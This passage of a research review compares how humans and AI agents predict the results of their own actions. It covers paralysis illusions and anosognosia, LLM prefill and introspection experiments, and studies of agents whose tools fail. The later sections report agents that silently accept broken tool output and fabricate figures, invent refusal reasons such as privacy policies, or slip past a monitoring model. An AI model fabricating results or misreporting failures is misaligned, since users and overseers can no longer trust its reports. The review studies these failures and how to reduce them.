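This repair depends on feedback. Douglas and colleagues relabelled the model's games as failures whenever it had not found the code, which they could do only because they knew the outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model trains on text that includes its own output, it will only confirm its own delusions. The two findings are compatible because the padlock model trained on its actions and their real outcomes, whereas the language model would be training on its actions alone.

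It also matters who took each action. On the water line, a thousand openings by an expert would all be followed by a flow of ten, but only about two hundred of a thousand openings by the controller would be. A model trained on both sets without labels for who acted would put the chance of a flow of ten at 60%, when it should be 100% after an expert's command and 20% after the controller's.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which an agent treats its action as evidence about what it will do later. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates those winners will therefore usually start with a heart, even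 though it would play two more diamonds and win if it started with a diamond. Retraining also helps here. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised the average score of a noughts-and-crosses model that imitated winning games from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

### When the two probabilities coincide

The distinction makes no difference to the predicted outcome if the agent can already see everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. With a working pressure gauge, the controller gets the same prediction either way:

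$$P(o \mid \theta, a) = P(o \mid \theta, do(a))$$

The two are also the same if the actions in the training data were random, because no hidden condition could then have influenced them. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference will be small if the agent's other observations indirectly reveal the hidden condition.

Control engineers usually avoid the delusion without thinking about it. A Kalman filter takes the command as a given number and does not model its cause. The error can still occur when an engineer estimates the command's effect from logs. An engineer using the expert logs would conclude that opening the valve produces ten litres a minute, but a controller that opens it without knowing the pressure will get eighteen on average.

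### Does a causal forward model make an agent safer?

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, October 2026) tested whether building the idea of intervention into an agent's forward model makes the agent safer. The causal model learns which variables influence which and has a separate small network for each variable. An action replaces the network of the variable it sets and affects other variables only through the learned links. The three comparison models, including a small Transformer, took the action as another input.

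Madapathi ran them on seven simulated systems whose true workings were known, each with ten or twenty variables. In each episode, a planner used a forward model to simulate six possible actions three steps ahead. It rejected any action predicted to push a "safety variable" past a threshold, chose the best of the rest, and took no action if none remained. The actions set other variables, so the model had to predict their indirect effects on the safety variable.

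Some systems were harder than others, so Madapathi normalized the rate of safety violations $v$:

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{oracle}}}{v_{\text{no model}} - v_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The oracle simulates the true system, while the planner with no model assumes that actions change nothing. If the oracle violates the safety limit in 10% of episodes and the planner with no model does so in 30%, a planner that does so in 15% scores 0.25.

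Madapathi also tested each competing model with a "do-wrapper". The wrapper runs the model to predict what would happen with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and then continues the prediction from there. For the valve, it would predict the next state of the line, change the valve's position to "open", and then predict the flow. The designer only needs to know which variables each action sets.

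| Forward model | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best competing model, with do-wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal, using learned latent factors | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Causal, using latent factors, with do-wrapper | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 in the first column is within the noise. The causal model has a clearer advantage when an action sets two variables at once, which never happened in training. The do-wrapper helped every competing model. For example, it lowered the Transformer's score in the first column from 0.45 to 0.36.

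The causal model did worst when it had to learn its own internal variables, or latent factors. It then applied an action on the third observed variable to the third latent factor, but nothing in training ensured that the two corresponded. It is as if the controller's "open" command changed an internal quantity that mixed valve position with pressure. The wrapper removed much of this error by applying the action to the observed variable.

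Madapathi has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with the Transformer. The original model had learned an empty causal graph in every run, meaning it found no variable that influenced another. The original task also required knowing only that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, and its unsafe values lay outside the range the models had trained on. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

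The new study does not test for auto-suggestive delusions, because its training data came from random actions, which no hidden condition could have influenced. That probably also explains why the explicit do-operator added so little. When Madapathi let the causal model learn the effect of setting a variable instead of building it in, the model's score changed only from 0.25 to 0.26. The causal model's advantage here is in predicting the effects of unfamiliar actions in a system whose variables the designer has already identified.

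### Can an agent work out what it did?

Some researchers doubt that agents need efference copies. In active inference, a theory of brain function, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between the brain's predictions and its sensory input. Many of its supporters hold that the brain predicts what the body is about to feel, and reflexes then move the body until the prediction comes true. In this account, the brain keeps no record of its commands and infers from its senses what it has been doing. They argue that this is simpler and more biologically plausible than computing a command for every desired movement.

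*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared ten simulated agents that knew their past actions with ten that had to infer them. In a T-shaped maze, the agents that knew their actions reached the goal consistently from episode 33, apart from a few lapses. The others did so from episode 36 but made somewhat more mistakes overall. On a three-by-three grid, all ten action-aware agents first succeeded together in episode 37, and all ten action-unaware agents in episode 38. Both groups later relapsed, and performance dropped further among the action-unaware agents.

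The paper describes action-unaware agents as being "at a severe disadvantage" because they have to consider what they might have done as well as what to do next. The maze allowed 64 sequences of three moves. After two moves, an agent that remembers them has only four sequences left to compare, while an action-unaware agent still has to weigh all 64. The two agents performed similarly, but the action-unaware agent needed more inference.

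We can learn little about missing feedback from these results, because the agents observed their location at every step in both environments. An agent that has learned how moves change its location can work out its last move from its current location. If a controller chose at random between "open" and "shut", kept no copy of the command and received ⊥, it could not tell which command it had sent. The efference copy is therefore most valuable when feedback is missing, a case these experiments did not test.

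### Do language models keep an efference copy?

A language model writes by predicting a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and reading it back as input. It therefore has a full record of its output, but receives it through the same channel as everyone else's words. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then reads the guess back as part of the text and may treat it as evidence that Maxwell is the author. A fabricated tool result could mislead the model in the same way. To avoid this, the model would need to keep track of which words were its own and whether it had any grounds for them.

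Chat formats label the model's turns, but a user or developer can write text into one of those turns, which is called prefilling. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling at Anthropic to test whether models can tell what they intended to say:

1. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks what word it brings to mind.
2. The experimenter fills in an unrelated answer, such as "bread".
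3. In the next turn, the experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The models usually called the prefilled word "bread" an accident. They could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and noticing that the word didn't fit. To find out whether they also used their earlier internal state, Lindsey repeated the test while adding a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's internal activity as it processed the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the prefilled word didn't have this effect. Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on the pattern matching the prefilled word and not just on the interference.

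This suggests that the model compares the word in the text with a stored prediction of what it was about to write. The prediction resembles an efference copy but is not quite one, because the model makes it before the word is randomly sampled. If the model gives "bread" a probability of 1%, it will produce "bread" about once in a hundred times, and the word will then look as foreign to it as a prefilled one. A prefilled word that matches the prediction will look like the model's own.

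The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey describes the introspective abilities in the study as "highly unreliable". In a separate test, Opus 4.1 had to detect that Lindsey had injected a concept and then name it, and it succeeded about 20% of the time. The experiments used only a few prompts, and the models' training did not include such injections.

Later work questions how well models can identify their own states in tests of that second kind. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the naming test on Qwen and Llama models, which often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, strongly favoring "apple". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) discusses the possibility that such models only detect that something is abnormal. An efference copy has to specify the action, so detecting an abnormality would not be enough.

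Other evidence does not depend on models' self-reports. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models each other's answers and measured the spread of their next-token predictions. Every model's predictions were less spread out on its own text than on any other model's. A base model, trained only to predict text, showed no such difference, and neither did the smallest chat models. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, which is a kind of prediction error. They found that models use a different mechanism when asked directly whether a response was prefilled.

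In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can tell their own text from text inserted in their name. They collected simple preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. When asked in the most effective way, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign, so a model can react to a mismatch that it does not report.

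Models were less reliable at recognising their own work on longer tasks. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a solution as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every solution, including most of its own successful ones. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some transcripts. Opus 4.5 cited these as a sign that the text was not its own, and its answers changed substantially when Wang and colleagues removed the tags.

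## What do people perceive when feedback about a movement is missing or false?

When a person tries to move a limb that has lost all feeling, the command is their only information about the movement, and they usually feel the limb move even though it stays still. When feedback is present but false, healthy people adjust their movements to it and notice little of the error. Some paralysed patients report a movement although the motionless hand is in plain view. In most of these cases, what people perceive matches what they meant to do, and how closely it matches depends on the quality of the feedback, the joint, and the errors they have recently experienced.

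### Moving a hand in the dark

Wolpert and colleagues used a Kalman filter to simulate how people misjudge the position of a hand they can't see. The misjudgements came from an experiment in which eight people made 300 movements each. Each person held a motorised handle and saw their arm for two seconds. The light then went out, and they slid the hand left or right, up to 30 cm, until a tone sounded. They used the other hand to move a cursor to where the unseen thumb seemed to be. The motors helped the movement with a force of 0.3 newtons on some trials and resisted it with the same force on others.

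Subjects thought they had moved further than they had. The average overestimate reached 0.9 cm in movements lasting about a second and was smaller in longer ones. The variance of the estimates also rose over the first second, then levelled off at about 2 cm² (a standard deviation of 1.4 cm).

Dead reckoning, which adds up the commands without using the senses, can't produce this pattern. It has no way to correct errors, so both the overestimate and the variance would have kept growing. Sensing alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The sense of position in the muscles and joints should work about as well two seconds after the light goes out as half a second after, so there is no obvious reason for the errors to rise and then level off.

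A Kalman filter reproduces both curves because its gain changes. Just after a clear view of the arm, the filter's variance is close to zero, so its estimate depends almost entirely on the forward model, including the model's mistakes. As the variance grows, so does the gain, and the sense of position starts to correct the estimate.

The overestimate itself is weak evidence for the filter, since Wolpert and colleagues built that error into their simulation. The trials with an added force are a better test. The helping force increased the overestimate and the resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the variance, just as in the simulation.

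Darling, Wall and colleagues (2018), however, concluded in *Pointing to One's Moving Hand* that internal models do not make the sense of position more acute. They asked 19 people to touch their moving left index finger with their right one. Both results could be right if people rely on prediction less when their sensory feedback is good, in which case prediction should matter most when feedback is missing.

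### Trying to move a paralysed hand

In *Motor commands can produce sensations of displacement of the hand* (2006), Gandevia, Smith and colleagues reported that six people who tried to move a paralysed limb had a large illusion of movement. McCloskey and Torda had reported no such illusion in 1975.

Gandevia and colleagues fixed each subject's right hand in a frame and inflated a cuff around the upper arm to cut off the blood supply. Eventually the subject was paralysed from just below the elbow down and could feel nothing there except the pain of a pinch. The subject then tried to bend the wrist one way or the other with 30% of full strength, and used the left hand to point to where the right hand seemed to be. The researchers had taken the same measurements before inflating the cuff, while the subject pushed against the frame with normal feeling.

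| Attempted movement | Felt displacement with normal feeling | Felt displacement under the block |
|---|---|---|
| Flexing the wrist | 2.4° | 21.1° |
| Extending the wrist | 5.4° | 30.5° |

The actual wrist angle did not change during any of these efforts. The effort shifted the felt position only slightly with feedback, but six to nine times as much without it.

A rough calculation shows how much weight the subjects may have given to the command. Suppose that felt position is a weighted average,

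$$\text{felt} = w \times \text{predicted} + (1-w) \times \text{sensed}$$

and that the illusion under the block is the whole of the prediction. The sensed displacement was zero, so the weight on the prediction with normal feeling was $w = 2.4/21.1 \approx 0.11$ for flexing and $5.4/30.5 \approx 0.18$ for extending. These figures are only illustrative. The six subjects varied a lot, and a hand pushing against a frame feels the frame, which may change the prediction as well as the sensation.

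The illusion also grows as dead reckoning would. Walsh, Gandevia and Taylor, in *Phantom hands*, describe a later experiment with the same kind of block, in which subjects felt the hand move continuously rather than jump to a new place. The phantom hand moved further when the effort was longer, and both further and faster when it was stronger.

These subjects had lost the use of the arm over half an hour and must have noticed. If they had taken that into account, they would have predicted no movement. They still felt the hand where a forward model of a working arm would predict it to be, so the process that located the hand apparently did not use what they could work out about the block.

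The effect may vary across the body. Walsh, Proske and colleagues (2012), in *The contribution of motor commands to position sense*, tested 20 people at the wrist and 20 at the elbow, all with normal feeling. When subjects tensed their wrist muscles without moving, the angle they felt shifted by 7° to 9° if they showed it with a pointer. If they matched it with the other wrist, it shifted by 13° for flexing and 5° for extending. Neither method showed a significant shift at the elbow. This agrees with earlier negative results from loaded elbows, but these results don't show what a person would feel at an elbow without feedback. The brain might give the motor command less weight at the elbow while the senses are working.

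### Movement felt without any attempt

People who try hard to move a dead hand might report movement because they expect effort to produce it. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that required no effort. Subjects relaxed with their eyes shut while a magnetic coil over the scalp stimulated one brain area at a time with half-second bursts of pulses. They then rated the movement they felt from 0 to 5, where 5 was the sensation they had felt when the coil stimulated their primary motor cortex at the start.

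Christensen and colleagues stimulated the brain with a coil before and during a nerve block, using a cuff on the arm in ten people and a spinal injection for the legs in six. Under the block, subjects still felt movement when the coil was over the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, or the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Stimulating a control site further back in the brain produced significantly less sensation of movement. The block weakened the sensation from the primary motor cortex but had little effect on the sensation from the premotor cortex. Weaker stimulation of the primary motor cortex, chosen to match the premotor sensation before the block, also lost some of its effect during it.

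Christensen and colleagues therefore propose that the premotor cortex issues the efference copy. If so, the copy leaves well before the command reaches the arm, and a fault in the arm cannot alter it. The evidence for this exact site is weaker than the evidence for the illusion. In the leg experiment, stimulating areas that process touch also made participants feel movement during the block. By contrast, when surgeons in a study by Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex of awake patients with an electrode, the patients' limbs moved but the patients did not feel the movement.

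### When the screen shows a different movement

False feedback is a harder test than missing feedback because it gives the person an observation that disagrees with their prediction. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) asked people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and reflected a computer screen showing the line, which was tilted by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees on some trials. The subjects steered their hands the other way, so the line on the screen came out straight. When asked afterwards which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had veered from straight ahead. They also did poorly when they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed.

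This result counts against the idea that people perceive their efference copies. The commands they sent moved the hand off to one side, so an accurate prediction from those commands would have included that deviation. Their reports were closer to the straight line they had intended and had also seen on the screen. The experiment can't separate the influence of the intention from that of the display, but it does show that the information that guides a correction may not be available for a report.

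People don't lose all of this information. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people steer a cursor with a joystick, and rotated its path by about 20 degrees on most trials. After each trial, the subjects said whether they had noticed a rotation and how sure they were. They detected 67% of the rotations, with false alarms on 17% of the normal trials. Someone who judged only by how far the cursor had strayed, with the same rate of false alarms, would have detected 42%. The subjects must also have used something else, perhaps their own corrections.

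When people missed a rotation, they were less confident in their answer the further the cursor had strayed. Pereira and colleagues calculated how much of the information behind each yes-or-no answer also went into the confidence rating, with 1 meaning all of it. The ratio was 0.96 when people reported no rotation and 0.99 when they reported one. Asking people how confident they are may therefore help detect rotations they fail to report.

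Experience also changes which errors people notice. In *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, Preston and Newport (2014) had 22 people reach for targets while a cursor represented their hidden hand. The cursor was accurate in one training session, while in another the computer rotated its path at random by 2 to 10 degrees to either side. After each session, the subjects made 56 more reaches and judged whether they or the computer had controlled the cursor.

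The subjects claimed the movement as their own in 62.9% of these trials after accurate training and in 68.7% after noisy training. Their aim was no worse. Over both sessions, they claimed 93% of unaltered movements, 86% of those rotated by 4 degrees and 28% of those rotated by 12 degrees. Preston and Newport mention an earlier experiment that used only unaltered movements and 4-degree rotations. People claimed fewer than half of the rotated movements in that experiment, so the range of errors people see seems to affect which movements they claim.

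Preston and Newport conclude that noise raises the threshold at which an error reaches awareness. The increase in "me" answers did not differ reliably between small and large rotations, so the subjects may just have become more willing to give that answer. Either change is partly sensible, because a person who learns that the feedback is unreliable should give less weight to a mismatch, just as a Kalman filter lowers its gain when sensor noise rises. But a real fault then has to be larger before the person notices it.

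### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left side of the body, a condition called hemiplegia. Some patients with hemiplegia deny that they are paralysed, and doctors call this denial anosognosia. When asked to lift the paralysed arm, they may insist that they just did.

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, turned this into an experiment. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without it, and placed a lifelike rubber hand where each patient took it for their own left hand. They then varied what the patient expected:

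- the patient was to move the hand
- an experimenter was to move it
- nobody was to move it

In the critical trials the rubber hand stayed still, and the experimenter asked whether the left hand had moved. The patients with anosognosia were more likely than those without it to say that it had when they had meant to move it. When they expected the experimenter to move the hand, or expected no movement, they could see that it was still. The patients without anosognosia did not claim to have moved the hand under any of the instructions.

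The view of the hand was the same each time, so poor eyesight, inattention to the left side, or a general failure to notice contradictions cannot explain the difference. But with four people in each group, even a complete separation between the groups would arise by chance one time in 35, so the finding needs support from other kinds of evidence.

*Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, by Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, describes a study in which researchers showed patients a handle, half pink and half yellow, and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it with their paralysed hand. The researchers compared the answers with how the patients grasped the handle with their healthy hand, since each hand's grip mirrors the other's. The answers matched about 80% of the time, with no difference between the eight patients who denied their paralysis and the ten who acknowledged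 it. Both groups were less accurate than healthy people.

Patients who deny their paralysis can evidently still plan a movement, but so can patients who know they are paralysed, so the ability to plan cannot be what distinguishes the two groups. The error must occur when the brain compares the planned movement with the evidence of what happened.

### Where might the comparison fail?

Researchers have placed the fault in different parts of the comparator loop. Kenneth Heilman proposed that these patients form no intention to move, so they predict no movement and are not surprised when the arm stays still. Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert thought that the patients do predict a movement but lack the sensory information that would contradict it. Anna Berti and colleagues put the fault in the comparator itself. Preston and Newport favour the view that the comparator works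 but has too high a threshold for detecting a mismatch.

| Proposed fault | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No intention to move | One patient did not tense the chest muscles when asked to squeeze with the weak hand | That patient could still squeeze a little, and another patient tensed the right muscles when asked to reach |
| Missing or neglected feedback | Many of these patients also neglect the left side of space | Either condition can occur without the other |
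| Damaged comparator | Some patients have damage in areas thought to compare commands with feedback | Awareness often returns within weeks |
| Threshold too high | A patient known as GG corrected large errors without noticing them | The direct evidence comes from a single patient |

GG is informative because he was also unaware of errors in his healthy right hand. When researchers shifted the visual feedback from that hand by a large amount, he never reported a problem but made crude corrections, so some comparison must still have been taking place. He behaved like Fourneret and Jeannerod's healthy subjects, but with much larger errors.

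The rubber hand result is hardest to explain with Heilman's proposal, because a patient who formed no intention should have no reason to feel a movement. The other three proposals are harder to tell apart and are not mutually exclusive, and Jenkinson and Fotopoulou think a full explanation may need to combine several theories. The anatomy doesn't settle the matter. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* links the denial mainly to damage in the premotor cortex and the insula, a deeper region, while Preston and Newport also cite work that links it to frontal and parietal networks and to larger areas of damage in general.

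Some features of the condition don't look like faults in a comparator. Some patients deny that an arm is paralysed but accept that a leg is, which would require a separate comparator for each limb. Others admit the paralysis but still try to walk, or deny it but stay in bed. Patients who overrate their own ability to walk sometimes answer correctly when a doctor asks how well the *doctor* would walk in the same state. Answers can also depend on how a question is worded. For example, a patient may deny that an arm is weak but agree that it is sometimes "naughty".

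A comparator that failed during each attempt would also not explain why patients still believe they can walk after falling. To keep that belief, they must fail both to notice the outcomes and to learn from them.

### Getting a patient to notice

If the fault lies in comparing intention with outcome, making the outcome obvious might help. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a man who strained to lift his paralysed limbs when asked, then exclaimed "oh, dear me, it's not moving". His awareness soon faded. In another study, doctors preparing four patients for epilepsy surgery produced temporary anosognosia by injecting a sedative into an artery that supplies the brain. Attempting a movement improved awareness in three patients, but the fourth became aware only after both attempting a movement and seeing the result.

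A woman with severe anosognosia became aware of her paralysis, immediately and permanently, after watching a video in which an examiner asked her to reach out with her left hand and she failed to. Unlike with ordinary feedback, she saw herself from outside and was not trying to move while she watched. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that without an active intention to move, she had no prediction to override what she saw. Nobody could test which difference mattered because she had already recovered. She later said that she had kept hoping she could move, so emotion may also have played a part.

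These are single cases and very small groups, and many patients recover within weeks anyway. They make it plausible that repeatedly checking intention against outcome would help, but they don't show how often it would help or for how long.

### Prediction as one cue among several

The comparator model also aims to explain the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. According to the model, people feel that they caused an event when it matches their prediction, and that something else caused it when it doesn't. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, contrasts this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory that people have no conscious access to the workings of the motor system. In Wegner's theory, people infer that they caused an action if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits what happened, and they see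 no other plausible cause.

Both theories can explain some false feelings of control. Moore cites a survey of New York pedestrian crossings in which most of the buttons did nothing and timers changed the lights. A pedestrian presses the button and expects the lights to change, and they do. The prediction matches the outcome, so the comparator detects no error, and the pedestrian sees no cause other than the button.

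Moore's own research examines what happens when an expected outcome fails to arrive. People tend to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, and researchers use this shift as an indirect measure of agency. In one experiment, pressing a key sometimes produced a tone. When the tone was likely, the judged time of the key press shifted towards the tone's expected time even on trials where no tone came, but when the tone was unlikely, the shift appeared only if it sounded.

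Neither theory predicts both halves of this result. Moore and colleagues propose that people combine several cues, weighting each by its reliability. People can then rely on a strong prediction when the outcome is missing, but depend on the outcome when the prediction is weak. Moore describes people with schizophrenia who relied unusually heavily on visual feedback when judging their own movements, which this theory would predict if their predictions are unreliable. He adds that the theory needs more thorough testing.

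The cue-weighting account fits the paralysed hands well, since the command determined what people perceived once there was no other cue. Anosognosia is harder to explain this way, because a clear view of a motionless hand is about as reliable as a cue can be, and a system that weighted its cues properly would rely on it.

### Which of these findings apply to artificial agents?

Probability theory justifies weighting a prediction by its reliability, so the principle applies to a valve controller as much as to a wrist. The illusion under the nerve block points to a mistake that a designer can avoid. If the efference copy branches off before the place where a fault occurs, the forward model will predict a movement that the fault has made impossible. People seem unable to change this for a numb arm, but an engineer can take the copy further downstream, for example by measuring the current that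 reaches the valve's motor. The controller will then predict no change in flow when the motor has no power.

Preston and Newport's result suggests a drawback of letting an alarm adapt to noise. Suppose the controller raises an alarm when a prediction error exceeds three standard deviations of the meter's usual noise. If that standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.5 litres a minute, the alarm threshold rises from 1.5 to 4.5, and a leak of 3 litres a minute will not trigger the alarm. The adjustment prevents false alarms, but the controller should also report that it can no longer detect small leaks.

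Fotopoulou and colleagues' experimental design applies to agents with learned forward models better than their explanation does. An experimenter can keep the sensor reading fixed, change only who sent the command, and compare the agent's reports. Some difference between the reports is reasonable when the reading is ambiguous, because a valve is more likely to be open after a command to open it. A clear reading should remove nearly all of that difference. If the controller puts the chance of an open valve at 95% after its own command, and the reading is a thousand times more likely if the valve is shut than if it is open, the chance should fall to about 2%, so a controller that still reports an open valve is reporting what it intended.

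Such a failure would probably have different causes in a machine. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a controller has a patient's hopes or a threshold for conscious awareness. Pereira and colleagues' subjects became less confident when they missed an error, but an artificial agent may not. That depends on how the agent produces its confidence, so designers have to measure it. GG and many healthy people corrected errors that they could not describe, which is a reason to test an agent's reports separately from its control.

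## What do trained AI systems do when feedback is missing?

Trained AI systems tend to fill a gap in their feedback with whatever their training makes likely, and they often report the result as if they had observed it. They do this much less often when something flags the failure, and most often when a broken tool returns a plausible answer. Developers can train models to decline when an input is missing, but these models also refuse some questions they could have answered.

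### Agents that learned to fill the gaps

An agent can learn a forward model because it often can't see its surroundings. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) showed this in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, using a method they called observational dropout. At each time step, the agent saw its real surroundings with probability $p$. Otherwise, it received an observation that a small neural network generated from the previous observation and the agent's last action. The researchers trained this network together with the agent's policy (the part that chooses actions) only to raise the agent's reward, not to predict what would happen next.

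In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. It could still do this when it saw only a tenth of the frames, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw a twentieth. To test what the network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new agents entirely on observations the network generated, then gave them the real task. Networks from agents that had seen about 3–5% of the frames worked best. The most successful new agents could swing the pole up but balanced it only briefly. An agent that saw most of the frames barely needed the network, so the network never learned how the pole moves.

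The networks also kept any errors that did not hurt the agent's performance. One simulated a pole that came to rest at a tilt. In a grid world of apples and fires, a typical network predicted the next view reliably only for moves down and to the right. A racing agent could drive with 70% of its frames hidden, but during one long gap between visible frames, its network predicted a bend that did not exist, until a real frame corrected it.

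The policy's input did not mark which observations were real, so the policy had no way to represent a missing observation (⊥) and could not become less certain during a gap. It still worked because each real frame reset the network.

Later work supports the idea that capable agents acquire such models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier proof that anyone can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from a sufficiently general agent. The proof now covers agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that act partly at random, although the reconstruction is less accurate for the random ones. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) argues that models trained only to make plausible predictions may merge two futures that look alike but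 call for different actions, such as a push that moved a hidden object and a push that missed it.

### Agents with broken tools

Agents built on language models get much of their feedback from tools, such as programs that read files or query databases. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke such tools in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with known answers and assigned one of nine faults to each of 2,100 runs. Every task had another way to reach the answer. They classified each final answer as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported claim) or an honest failure (the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result).

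| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's ability to work around a fault doesn't reliably predict whether it will be honest when it can't.

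The type of fault mattered too. In one run, a truncated read gave an agent half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | 16% | 28% |
| Permission denied | 15% | 78% |
| Login required | 13% | 53% |
| Database locked | 6% | 39% |

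The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. In some of these, for example, the tool had only one row to return. But fault type explained only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%, so most of the variation came from other sources, such as the task.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts the faulty data as valid when it first arrives, doesn't retry or mention a problem, and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

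One experiment tested whether the tool's response caused the fabrication by changing only that response and keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when they got partial data, 20% when they got a valid but empty result, and 16% when the tool said the data was unavailable. Between the first and last of these conditions, DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% to zero, but the rate for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell only from 37% to 33%.

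When a call visibly and persistently failed, agents that retried it three or more times made things up in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for agents that retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying makes an agent honest, because agents retry more when a fault is obvious, and an obvious fault is also easier to report.

Three changes to the set-up help to explain where the errors come from:

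- Without written reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17% to 26% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data.
- An instruction never to invent data lowered the overall rate to 14%. It cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but on partial data the rate stayed about the same (38% before, 40% after).
- A second, stronger model that monitored the agent, together with code that looked for the agent's figures in the tool outputs, lowered the overall rate to 11%. On partial data the rate fell only to 32%.

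In the last case, the monitor was unlikely to catch the problem because it started checking after an error message, and truncated data doesn't produce one. The code was also unlikely to catch it, since a total computed from half the rows does follow from what the tool returned.

### When nothing flags the failure

In a simpler experiment, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance. The researchers forced the model to call the tool and made sure that the tool never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value without a warning, or refused and invented a reason, such as a privacy policy. With a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of answers were dishonest.

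| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | OK | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A record without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A record cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |

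The last two rows are flagged failures and the others are unflagged. The model never answered dishonestly in 172 flagged cases. It gave a value with a warning in only one of 5,111 responses.

The 45% should be interpreted with care because it includes answers that simply repeat what the tool returned. If the answer gives the balance as "REDACTED", the user can see that something went wrong, but neither the user nor a program that passes the answer on can detect a made-up balance.

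Truncated data was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' tool study but nearly the mildest in Sethi and colleagues', probably because of what the truncation left behind. In the first study's sales table, it left rows that an agent could add up, while in the second's account record, it removed the only number that could serve as an answer. In both studies, agents went wrong most often when the tool left something where the answer should be.

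The two studies also had different results for flagged failures, which led to no dishonesty in one and about 15% fabrication in the other. This may be because the tasks differed. Gemini had one question, one tool and no other sources, while the other agents worked through several steps with other sources available, which gave them more material for a wrong answer. Two of those agents were also much weaker models than Gemini, which may have contributed.

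### A line that declares the status

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt that required the model to write a line declaring the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model's answers improved on 92 of the 688 questions and got worse on one. The researchers describe the addition as a single sentence, but the full text is several sentences long and lists things that count as a failure.

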